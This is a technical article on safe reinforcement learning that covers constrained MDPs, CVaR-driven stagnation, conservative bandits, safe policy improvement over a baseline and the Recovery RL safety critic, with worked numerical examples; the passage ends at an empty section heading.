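# Separating optimistic exploration from pessimistic execution in safe reinforcement learning

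## Why cautious learners stop learning, and four ways to split exploring from acting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain harms, often while it is still learning. These aims conflict because an agent discovers good actions by trying ones whose results it cannot yet predict, and an agent that strongly avoids risk rejects those actions. It may then stagnate, settling on poor behaviour or on doing nothing, because it never tries the better actions or never learns from them. In one family of remedies, some part of the system takes risks to gather data, while the part whose behaviour counts stays cautious.

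### States, policies and costs

*Reinforcement Learning* (Buffet, Pietquin and Weng, 2020) describes a loop in which an agent observes its state, performs an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. For a delivery robot, the state might be its position and battery level, the action a motor command, and the reward a point for each parcel delivered. A policy maps each state to an action or to probabilities over actions. Many agents also learn a critic, a function that predicts future reward or cost from a state and an action, and use its predictions to improve the policy.

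Safety could enter this loop as a penalty inside the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue against that. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour; if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing; and a designer has no way to check the choice before training. They prefer the constrained Markov decision process, which keeps a separate account of costs. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

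$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $c$ the cost of taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor that gives later steps less weight, and $d$ is the cost limit. The goal is to maximise expected reward while keeping expected cost below $d$.

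OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this problem, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine in advance, and reckless driving can be profitable if trips pay well enough. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it. This adjustable fine is called a Lagrange multiplier.

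A constraint violation is an event or an accumulated cost that the safety requirement forbids. Some requirements limit an average, but *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) also describes limits that must hold at every step, such as a cap on a robot's torque, where one breach can ruin the hardware.

The constrained problem defines which policy is best, but not how the agent should behave while learning it, and it doesn't require the policy that gathers the data to be the one that engineers later deploy. The exploration policy, which many papers call the behaviour policy, acts while the agent gathers data. The target policy is the one the agent is learning, for deployment. Off-policy learning means learning about one policy from data that another policy collected, and most of the remedies below depend on it. In its purest form,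 the agent never acts during learning. For example, *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed set of records left by some behaviour policy to look for a high-reward policy that respects a cost limit. Off-policy learning is limited by the data's coverage, because if the exploration policy never takes an action, its records hold no direct evidence about that action.

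### Judging by the worst outcomes

A limit on average cost allows rare disasters. A policy with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 500 in the hundredth has an average cost of 5, which satisfies a limit of 10. Risk-averse methods therefore often use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at level α is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes.

Take 100 episodes, of which 90 return 10, eight return 0 and two return −50. The plain average is 8. The worst ten episodes are the eight zeros and the two disasters, so CVaR at level 10% is −100 divided by 10, or −10. At level 2% it is −50, and at level 100% it is just the average again. A smaller α means a more cautious agent. For costs the worst outcomes are the highest ones. (Some papers write 1 − α where α stands here, so that their "level 0.9" means the worst 10%.)

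Bad outcomes have two sources, and exploration can reduce only one of them. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of an automated taxi. On a new day the taxi does not know which roads are busy, and it finds out by driving. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data. Traffic lights and pedestrians also delay the taxi at random, however well it knows the city. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the environment itself, which more data cannot remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) cautions that the two are not absolute notions, and that a change of context can turn one into the other. For example, a feed from the traffic-light controller would make some of the taxi's delays predictable.

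An agent that optimises the CVaR of total return avoids untried actions as well as dangerous ones, because this measure does not distinguish danger from lack of data.

### One hundred rounds

Suppose an agent has 100 rounds and two options. The known option gives a reward of 1 per round. The unknown option gives either 3 every round (probability 0.8) or −10 every round (probability 0.2). A single try reveals which, so all the uncertainty is epistemic.

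| Plan | Good case (0.8) | Bad case (0.2) | Expected total | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known option throughout | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Unknown option throughout | 300 | −1,000 | 40 | −1,000 |
| Try the unknown once, then keep the better | 300 | 89 | 257.8 | 89 |

The 89 comes from losing 10 in one round and then gaining 1 in each of the next 99. Before the learner has tried the unknown option, its expected reward per round is 0.4, less than the known option's 1. The third plan is attractive only because it lets the learner find out what the unknown option yields and then switch.

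Now suppose the agent judges plans by the average of their worst 10% of outcomes. The bad case has probability 20%, so it fills that worst tenth, and the agent refuses the try because it yields 89 there, against 100 for the known option. With n rounds left, the try yields n − 11 in the bad case and the known option yields n, so the agent refuses in every later round too. A longer horizon does not help. With a million rounds left, the try still falls 11 short in the bad case, and the agent refuses it even though the possible gain is now two million. The agent will accept the try if α is less extreme. When it averages over the worst 25%, it values the try at 131.2 and takes it. The threshold is just above 21%.

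Rigter and colleagues ran an experiment with much the same structure. Their agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet in each of six stages on a game whose odds it does not know. Its initial belief puts the chance of winning at 10 in 11 on average. The agent that optimised CVaR at level 3% finished with the 10 units it started with, while the one that optimised it at level 20% averaged 46.84. A risk-neutral planner averaged 59.36, but its worst 3% of episodes ended with nothing.

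With a 1-in-11 chance of losing the first bet, abstaining is the best policy for the objective given to the agent at 3%, so a better optimiser would also abstain. This kind of stagnation ends only with a change to the objective, to what is risked on each try, or to who does the trying.

In another kind of failure, the objective favours a better policy but the learning process fails to find it. This can happen without risk aversion. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, describes the hot stove effect, in which a learner that returns to what looks good and avoids what looks bad corrects its overestimates, because it keeps sampling those options, but not its underestimates. *Adaptation as information restriction* derives a bias against both risky and novel alternatives from this effect, and finds that the bias is weaker when learning is slower or less precise. Risk aversion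 makes the problem worse. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report a risk-averse agent that takes neither the risky nor the safe path through a maze. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, trace a similar failure to "blindness to success", in which an algorithm that learns only from its worst episodes discards the good ones.

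More data of the same sort will not help either agent. In the 100-round example, 99 rounds of the known option leave the 0.2 unchanged. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves more generally that in some cases no amount of data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, while one observation from elsewhere removes it. Young also shows that when a small share of the data does come from elsewhere, the number of samples needed is inversely proportional to that share, so a very small amount of exploration helps very little. An agent that tries the unknown option with probability 1 in 1,000 per round will go all 100 rounds without trying it about 90% of the time.

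### Four ways to split

If the cautious policy will not collect the decisive observation, another part of the system must. The proposals differ in where they separate the part that explores from the part that acts.

A split by time puts exploration first and cautious execution later. In the example, the designer orders a try in round one and accepts that it may lose 11. From round two on, the agent can be as cautious as the designer likes, because the uncertainty is gone and a certain 3 is still 3 in the worst 10% of cases. The change can also be gradual. Greenberg and colleagues start training with α at 100%, which is plain averaging, and slowly lower it to the level they want. Splitting by time moves the violations into early training, which is acceptable only if early mistakes are survivable.

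A split by state lets one policy explore away from danger and gives control to another near it. A safety critic, which predicts the probability or cost of future constraint violations, usually triggers the switch. The second policy is either a recovery policy, trained to reduce danger, or a baseline policy, a trusted existing policy whose performance or safety is known. The 100-round example is hard for this approach because the whole loss occurs in one step, with no warning state before it. The split works when danger builds up gradually or when dangerous states resemble ones the critic has already learned to recognise, though the critic also needs data to learn from.

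Splitting by estimate means that the agent assumes rewards are near the best that the data allow and costs are near the worst. A common method takes several estimates of the same quantity and uses their average plus a multiple of their spread, which makes little-known actions look attractive in terms of reward but dangerous in terms of cost. If the −10 in the example is treated as a low reward, the agent's optimism leads it to try the option at once. If it is treated as a cost, the agent stays where it was because its cost estimate is pessimistic. The method therefore helps an agent that is unsure where the rewards are much more than one that is unsure what is safe. McCarthy and colleagues go further and let their exploration policy use a low estimate of cost as well, which leaves most of the caution to a separate target policy.

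The last option is to split by place, exploring in a simulator or a sandbox (a closed-off copy of the working environment) and then acting in reality. A trial in a perfect simulator loses no reward. Exploring first is then worth 260 in expectation and never less than 100, so even the agent that looks only at its worst 10% of outcomes loses nothing by exploring. An imperfect simulator still helps. If it gives the wrong answer one time in twenty, a favourable result cuts the probability of the bad case from 20% to about 1.3%, and the agent in the example will then try the option in reality. But that figure depends on knowing the simulator's error rate, which is often unknown. Ray and colleagues note that most successes of reinforcement learning have relied on simulators, and expect that good enough simulators will not exist for many real problems, especially those involving people.

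Real systems mix these splits. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) combines the splits by place, by estimate and by state in one algorithm. The algorithm plans optimistically inside a learned model of the environment. When acting for real, it switches to a conservative policy if a pessimistic cost estimate reaches the limit.

### Two tests

One test of whether a split works is to count constraint violations separately in training and in deployment. Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as meeting the constraints in both phases, and Wendl and colleagues say that poor performance during learning is tolerable but unsafe behaviour is not. A single combined count would hide which phase the violations occurred in. An agent that crashed a thousand times in training and then drove perfectly would have no violations in deployment,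 and whether the earlier crashes matter depends on whether they happened in a simulator or on a street.

The other test is for stagnation, because a robot can avoid all violations by never moving. Ideally, researchers would compare the learner's return with that of the best policy that meets the same limits. They rarely know that policy, so they compare with a baseline policy or with the return that less cautious methods reach.

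Ray and colleagues measure most of this with three metrics: the final policy's return, its constraint satisfaction, and the average cost per step over all of training. Their results on 18 Safety Gym environments show why all three are necessary. They set the scores of PPO, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, to 1.

| Method | Return | Final violation | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
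| PPO, no constraint | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO with an adjustable fine | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm that tries to enforce the limit at every update, kept most of the unconstrained agent's return but also most of its violations. The adjustable penalty nearly eliminated violations by the final policy, but the agent lost three quarters of the return, and its cost rate during training was still about a quarter of the unconstrained rate. Some of the lost return may be an unavoidable result of the constraint rather than stagnation, because a robot that has to steer around obstacles reaches fewer goals than one that drives through them. Telling the two apart requires finding a policy that earns a higher return within the same limit.

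## Conservative bandits and policy improvement over a trusted baseline

Engineers who already run a trusted policy can measure a learner's safety and improvement against it. The learner violates its safety requirement if it collects much less reward than this baseline, and it has stagnated if it never collects more. The methods in this section limit exploration so that the reward from the baseline can offset any possible losses. They define safety in terms of reward, so a violation here is a shortfall in reward rather than an accident.

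### Saving up for exploration

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager suspects that another page design would earn more, but the company cannot afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. They model this as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the learner picks one of several options ("arms") in each round and sees only the reward of the arm it picked. Arm 0 is the baseline, with a known average reward $\mu_0$, and the other $K$ arms are unknown. If $I_s$ is the arm played in round $s$, the learner must satisfy

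$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every round } t.$$

In this section, α is the share of the baseline's reward that the learner is allowed to lose, not a CVaR level. The learner trains on the live website, so every violation during training is also a violation in deployment.

Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats four steps in each round:

1. For every unknown arm, compute a confidence interval: the average reward seen so far, plus or minus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate.
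2. Propose the arm whose interval has the highest upper end. This is the optimistic rule of a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound".
3. Add up the lower ends for all the pulls made so far and for the proposed one, counting baseline rounds at $\mu_0$. Subtract $(1-\alpha)\mu_0 t$.
4. If the result is zero or more, play the proposed arm. Otherwise play the baseline.

Suppose the baseline earns a reward of 0.5 per round, α is 0.1, and the proposed arm is untried, so its reward might be 0. The constraint requires a total reward of at least 0.45 per round, so each baseline round adds 0.05 to the learner's surplus. If the learner pulls the new arm after n baseline rounds and receives nothing, it has 0.5n against a requirement of 0.45(n + 1). The pull is therefore safe once 0.05n reaches 0.45, at n = 9. In general, the learner needs (1 − α)/α baseline rounds for each such pull,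 whatever the baseline earns, so at α = 0.01 it needs 99.

Exploration requires fewer baseline rounds as data come in. Once an arm's lower confidence bound reaches 0.3, a pull risks a shortfall of only 0.15, which three baseline rounds cover. At 0.45 or above, a pull requires no baseline rounds. The check also revalues old pulls at the current lower bound, so the learner recovers part of the margin it had set aside for them. With noisy rewards, however, the lower bound rises slowly. Under the simplest confidence interval that Wu and colleagues offer, with four unknown arms, a 1-in-10,000 chance of error and noise of variance 1, an arm that averages 0.6 needs about 140 pulls before its lower bound rises above zero. At nine baseline rounds per pull, that requires more than 1,200 baseline rounds for a single arm.

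The budget fixes one problem with the CVaR agent of the previous section, which refused to try the unknown option however many rounds remained. The known option gives a reward of 1, and the unknown one might give −10. A conservative learner with α = 0.2 can try the unknown option after 54 rounds of the known one. Over 100 rounds, its total reward is 192 if the unknown option is good and 89 if it is bad. With α = 0.1 it must wait 109 rounds, so it never tries the unknown option in a 100-round problem but does in a long enough one. Waiting helps because the budget grows with time while the possible loss from one try stays fixed.

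### What the constraint costs

Regret is the reward that a learner forgoes by not playing the best arm from the start. Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and has a regret after n rounds of at most the order of

$$\sqrt{nKL} \;+\; \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0},$$

where $L$ is a factor that grows only logarithmically. Unconstrained UCB already pays the first term, so the second is the price of the constraint.

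The obvious alternative to interleaving is to play the baseline until the accumulated margin above the safety constraint covers the worst loss that UCB could incur, and then to run UCB without the constraint. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst and show that it multiplies the worst-case regret by about $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$ instead of adding a term. With four unknown arms, a million rounds, α = 0.1 and a baseline of 0.5, and ignoring constants and logarithms, unconstrained UCB has a regret of about 2,000. Conservative UCB adds 80 to that, while BudgetFirst raises it to 40,000. Interleaving adds less regret because most exploratory pulls lose much less reward than the worst case, and the learner can use the difference for further exploration.

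No algorithm can avoid the added term in every environment. Wu and colleagues prove that, for long enough runs, any learner that meets the constraint has regret of at least roughly the larger of $\sqrt{Kn}/7.2$ and $K/(51.5\,\alpha\mu_0)$ in some environment. This lower bound matches the upper bound except for constants and the logarithmic factor, and it holds even if the constraint applies only to the last round. It is a worst-case bound, however. When the baseline is nearly the best arm and the others are clearly bad, the learner discards the bad arms quickly and loses little in the rounds when it plays the baseline to stay within the constraint.

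In the simulation, the mean reward was 0.5 for the baseline, 0.6 for one arm and 0.4 for three others. Regret rose as α approached zero, but with α = 0.1 Conservative UCB performed nearly as well as UCB in long runs. Another algorithm, which had to meet the constraint only at the end, had much lower regret because it could explore early. But it broke the constraint in the early rounds, when the manager is most likely to cancel the experiment.

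### Cheaper ways to pass the check

If arms are similar, pulling one can give the learner information about the others. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes each action by its features, such as those of an advertisement and of the visitor who sees it, and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of these features. The learner doesn't know the weights, but uses the data to construct a confidence set for them. It proposes the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the set. It then evaluates its past actions and the proposed one together under the least favourable weights, and plays the proposed action only if they still meet the constraint.

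They prove that this algorithm falls back on the baseline only a limited number of times, however long it runs. In their simulation, with 100 actions and the tenth best as the baseline, it never violated the constraint in the first 1,000 rounds at any α they tried. The unconstrained version violated it in a significant share of those rounds. Over 40,000 rounds, the two versions' regret per round converged, and did so faster for larger α.

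Conservative learners are still slower than they need to be. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of Conservative UCB that checked the constraint using the arms' true average rewards. Its regret was almost the same as unconstrained UCB's, so nearly all of Conservative UCB's extra regret came from loose lower bounds rather than the constraint itself.

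They made two changes. First, where the original check adds up a separate pessimistic estimate for every pull, theirs adds up the rewards the learner received and subtracts one margin for noise in the total. This margin is smaller than the separate margins combined because lucky and unlucky rounds partly cancel. Second, when the proposed arm fails the check, the learner looks for another arm that passes and might be better than the baseline, instead of going straight to the baseline. They tested the method on 70 problems with ten arms, a million rounds and α = 0.05, and reported results for the problem on which it had the smallest advantage. On that problem, the new bound alone cut regret by 43%, the new choice of arm by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. On real ratings of 40 jokes, with α = 0.01, the improved method's regret was less than half that of Kazerouni and colleagues'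 algorithm.

Garcelon and colleagues also relax the constraint, reasoning that a manager is more likely to check the accounts every few days than after every click. The learner may then fall below the required reward between checks, as long as it could make up the shortfall by playing the baseline until the next one. If the manager checks every ten rounds, the learner in the running example can make its exploratory pull in round one and play the baseline for the next nine. It gives up the same amount of reward as under the original constraint but gets the information nine rounds earlier.

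Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, further tightens the check for a baseline whose own reward is uncertain. Suppose a new page is expected to earn 0.1 more than the old one, and the only uncertainty is a seasonal effect of up to 0.2 in either direction that moves both equally. A check that compares the worst case for the new page with the best case for the old one puts the new page 0.3 behind, although it is certain to be 0.1 ahead. Cheng bounds the difference directly, so the shared error cancels, and reports that the learner falls back on the baseline much less often.

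The idea also works when the learner sees only which of two options a user prefers. In the experiments in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026), which ran for 10,000 rounds on 50 instances per setting, neither conservative algorithm violated the constraint in any setting. One unconstrained counterpart violated it in every setting, and the other in all but the loosest. The conservative algorithms lost the most performance when the constraint was tight, but one of them matched or beat its unconstrained counterpart when α was at least 0.05 or when there were only ten options.

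In Wu and colleagues' setting, the learner learns nothing from playing the baseline because it already knows the baseline's reward. It can learn from those rounds if the baseline is random. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) describes a 2025 algorithm by Müller and colleagues whose expected loss relative to the baseline stays constant over time, even when an adversary chooses the rewards. The result requires a baseline that plays every action with some positive probability, which lets the learner explore without departing from the baseline.

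### When actions change the state

In a bandit problem, no state carries over between rounds, so a bad pull lowers only that round's reward. In full reinforcement learning, an action also changes the state. If a warehouse manager tests a new ordering rule that runs down the stock, going back to the old rule does not restore the old earnings at once, because the old rule now starts from empty shelves. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an action can look safe for one step and still lead to states from which the learner can no longer meet the constraint. Playing the baseline from those states may not refill the budget right away.

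Their algorithm, CUCRL2, therefore checks whole policies instead of single actions. It keeps a set of models of the environment that fit the data, and proposes the policy with the highest long-run reward under the most favourable model. It checks this policy by evaluating it under the least favourable model and adding similarly pessimistic estimates for the exploratory policies it has already run. It also subtracts an allowance for policies that start in a bad state. Because the learner commits to a policy for a stretch of steps, the algorithm lets each stretch be at most one step longer than the last, which limits what it can lose before the next check.

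In the inventory problem used to test CUCRL2, the baseline earned 0.565 per step in the long run and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, then mixed in exploratory policies, and finally behaved like the unconstrained algorithm. It never violated the conservative constraint in the first 15,000 steps at any α tested, while the unconstrained algorithm often did, especially at small α. Staying with the baseline forever would have given up only 6% of the optimal reward.

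The guarantee is also weaker than in the bandit case, because the number of steps spent on the baseline can grow with the square root of the total number of steps. More seriously, the proof assumes that under any policy the system eventually gets from every state to every other. This holds when the bad outcome is overstocked shelves, but not when it is a wrecked robot, which cannot return to its earlier states.

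### No saving between episodes

A constraint on total reward over many episodes lets a learner do well in nine and fail completely in the tenth. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, object that good earlier episodes don't help a robot that damages itself while learning to walk. They require the policy used in each episode to have an expected reward of at least a threshold γ, set somewhat below the baseline's value, so surplus reward from earlier episodes can't offset a later shortfall. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) impose an equally strict rule on bandits, requiring a minimum expected reward in every round.

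The learner can still explore by randomising. In the running example, a policy that plays the untried arm with probability 0.1 and the baseline otherwise has an expected reward of at least 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which meets the limit in every round. On average the learner explores once in ten rounds, the same rate as before, but it doesn't have to wait before its first pull. However, the constraint covers only the policy's expected reward, so a round in which the learner pulls the untried arm can still give zero reward.

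Li and colleagues' algorithm, StepMix, extends this to episodes of H steps. It first computes an optimistic policy. For each h from 0 to H, it then builds a candidate that follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, and computes a pessimistic estimate of that candidate's value. StepMix finds the smallest h whose estimate reaches γ and mixes that candidate with its riskier neighbour, which leaves the baseline one step earlier. If the two estimates are 2.3 and 1.8 and γ is 2.2, the riskier candidate gets a weight of (2.3 − 2.2)/(2.3 − 1.8) = 0.2, so the mixture's pessimistic estimate is exactly 2.2. If no estimate reaches γ, StepMix plays the baseline and uses the data to improve its estimates.

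As in the bandit case, the constraint adds a term to the regret without changing the leading term. This added term grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the baseline's value and γ, so halving the permitted loss can quadruple the added term.

In simulations with five states, five actions and three steps per episode, StepMix reached the optimal policy without violating the constraint. An unconstrained algorithm also reached it, but violated the constraint in early episodes. Another experiment, with four states and two actions, compared StepMix with two earlier algorithms for constrained problems, and none of the three violated the constraint. One of the earlier algorithms, OptPess-LP, stayed on the baseline for the entire run because it never gathered enough data to identify another safe policy. It had as few violations as StepMix, so only the reward curve revealed its failure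 to improve.

These tests favour the method in one respect. Li and colleagues built the baseline from the optimal value function and had it choose actions at random, with better actions more likely, so that it tried every action occasionally. A real baseline that always takes the same action in a given state would provide much narrower data.

### Checking policies too complex to model

The algorithms so far need either a small table of states or a simple formula for rewards. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) removes that requirement. Its algorithm uses episodes produced by other policies to estimate what a proposed policy would earn. It does this by importance sampling, which reweights each recorded episode by how likely the new policy was to generate it. As in the earlier algorithms, it selects a policy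 using an optimistic estimate, then uses a pessimistic estimate to choose between running that policy and running the baseline.

On a task in which a car must build up momentum to climb a hill, their learner performed almost as well as the unconstrained version and never violated the constraint. The constraint was loose, since it let the learner lose half of the baseline's return of 17. They also had to cap the uncertainty margins at a hand-picked value. With other caps, the learner still converged but needed more than 5,000 iterations. The cap made the method practical, but with it the pessimistic estimate is no longer proven to be low enough.

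For neural networks, they replace importance sampling with learned critics and measure uncertainty by the disagreement among five of them. On two simulated robots, with a permitted loss of 20% and three runs each, the learner met the constraint most of the time. Meeting it every time required a stricter limit than the real one, because the critics overestimated returns even after the correction for uncertainty. Such overestimation is dangerous because it can lead the check to approve policies that it should reject.

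### Improving on the baseline without exploring

A company may not want a learning algorithm to act on its live system, so the learner instead uses records collected by the baseline to propose a better policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm for this setting. The user chooses a minimum performance, for example that of the baseline, and an error probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy that falls below the minimum with probability at most δ. It selects a candidate on one part of the records and tests it on another, because testing it on the data used to select it would overestimate its performance. The test computes a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return, a technique from the companion paper *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). If the bound is below the minimum, the company keeps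 the baseline.

Such a test needs a lot of data. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, the baseline averages 0.50, the candidate averages 0.55 and δ is 5%. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple and rather loose bound, requires about 600 episodes to confirm the improvement, even if the candidate itself generated them. If the episodes come from the baseline instead and are reweighted by factors of up to 10, the number rises a hundredfold, to about 60,000. These factors grow as the candidate differs more from the baseline, so the candidates that pass tend to be close to it. Thomas and colleagues used sharper bounds and demonstrated the method on a 4 × 4 grid, the hill-climbing car and a digital marketing problem with real data.

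*High Confidence Policy Improvement* also proposes repeating the process, so that each approved policy collects the data for the next improvement. The chance of at least one bad approval can then grow with each round. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"*, corrects the paper's figure for this chance over k rounds from 2δ to at most kδ. With δ at 5%, the chance over ten rounds could be as high as 50%. A company that wants to keep it to 5% over those ten rounds must set δ to 0.5% and collect more data for every round.

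This test accepts or rejects a policy as a whole, so a candidate with one doubtful action in one state may fail even if it is better everywhere else. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB, 2017) decides separately for each action in each state. It counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the records. Where the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. It gives the remaining probability in that state to the well-documented action with the highest estimated value.

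Suppose the baseline chooses actions A, B and C in some state with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the records contain them 50, 30 and 4 times, and the threshold is 10. C keeps its 0.2 because four examples are too few to judge it. If B looks better than A, B gets 0.8 and A gets nothing. Repeating this step across all states, with updated value estimates, leads to the policy that performs best in a model built from the records, among those the rule permits. The paper proves that, with high probability, this policy is at most a small margin worse than the baseline in the real environment.

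*Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can also lower the probability of an action with little data if it looks bad, but cannot raise the probability if it looks good. In the example, C would lose its 0.2 probability if its four results were poor. This variant does better in experiments, but only the strict version has the safety proof.

In practice the threshold is far lower than the proof requires. The 2019 paper used 10 examples per pair because that gave the best compromise in its experiments. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the amount of data needed for a guarantee substantial, and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) shows how to calculate the threshold from the permitted loss and the error probability. Estimation errors shrink with the square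 root of the count, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times the data. Unless SPIBB users have enough data for both, they therefore have to choose between a threshold that permits improvement and one that guarantees safety.

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) brings the idea back to agents that learn by acting. It uses the current policy as the baseline and limits how far each update can move from it, while the agent also learns a model of the environment. Under its theory, each update improves the policy, so each new baseline is better than the last. The algorithm matched or exceeded PPO on a benchmark of 57 Atari games, which shows that staying close to a baseline need not slow learning. However, the games are a weak test of safety because losing one does no harm.

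### When the check never passes

All of these methods fall back on the baseline under uncertainty, so they stagnate if the uncertainty never goes away. Under SPIBB, an action that the baseline never takes has a count of zero and a probability of zero, and more data from the same baseline will not change either number. The high-confidence test has a similar weakness, because the baseline's episodes contain no evidence about a candidate that relies on actions the baseline avoids. In a conservative bandit, the learner may run out of rounds before it has accumulated enough surplus reward to explore. Daoudi and colleagues note that if the baseline is already optimal and α is small, their check never passes. That case is harmless, but the learner cannot distinguish it from the harmful ones because it observes only that it keeps playing the baseline.

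The remedies are to accept a larger loss, choose a baseline that varies its actions, or get data from somewhere else. Only the people who run the system can make the first two decisions.

A constraint on average reward can permit rare disasters, just as a limit on average cost can. Suppose a policy earns 0.6 per round but wrecks a machine once in 10,000 rounds, while the baseline earns 0.5 and never wrecks one. If the records show the wreck as a round with zero reward, the policy averages 0.59994, well above the required 0.45. If the designer enters the wreck as a loss of 1,000, the average drops to about 0.5, which still meets the requirement. The policy therefore satisfies the constraint even if the learner has the exact probabilities.

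Entering the true loss also stops exploration. An untried arm might now give a reward of −1,000, and the same calculation that earlier gave nine baseline rounds now gives 20,009 before the learner can pull that arm once.

Du, Wang and Huang (2021), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems*, strengthen the constraint by applying it to the reward the learner has actually received and guaranteeing that it holds with certainty. Their check assumes that the next pull will yield zero reward, the lowest possible in their setting. This suits a start-up that must meet its debt payments whatever happens. A second version also penalises fluctuating rewards. The guarantee requires knowing the worst possible outcome of a single pull and having accumulated enough reward to absorb it. A company can offset a bad week of clicks with earlier gains, but no number of good rounds makes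 up for an injury, which is why the constrained formulation of the previous section tracks costs separately from reward.

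## Recovery RL: a task policy that explores and a recovery policy that takes over

If later successes cannot make up for a broken robot arm, the learner has to prevent the accident when it is about to happen. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to take a milk carton out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, someone has to mop up and replace the carton, and the robot learns nothing in the meantime.

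In Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues split control between two policies by state. A task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy takes over when a safety critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky. They argue that training a single policy for both reward and safety, as most earlier methods did, makes it worse at its task because the two goals conflict. The robot always acts through the combination of the task and recovery policies, called the composite policy, so this is both the exploration policy and the target policy.

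### What the safety critic estimates

Each state either is a constraint violation ($c = 1$) or is not ($c = 0$), and an episode ends at the first violation. The critic estimates the discounted probability that the composite policy $\pi$ will violate the constraint after taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

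This is a Bellman equation, which defines the value at one step in terms of the value at the next. If the current state is a violation, the value is 1, whatever happens later. Otherwise it is the expected value at the next step, multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$. When $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, the value is the probability of ever violating the constraint. When it is smaller, a violation that is certain to happen $k$ steps ahead gives a value of $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$.

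State-action pairs with a value above a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$ form the recovery set, and the switching rule follows directly:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q^{\pi}_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon_{\text{risk}},\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The two settings determine how early the recovery policy steps in. In one of the paper's maze tasks, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.15. A guaranteed collision two steps ahead has a value of 0.25 and triggers recovery, but one three steps ahead has a value of 0.125 and does not. A larger $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ triggers recovery earlier, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that if it is too large, high risk estimates spread over so many states that the critic can hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

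### One switching decision

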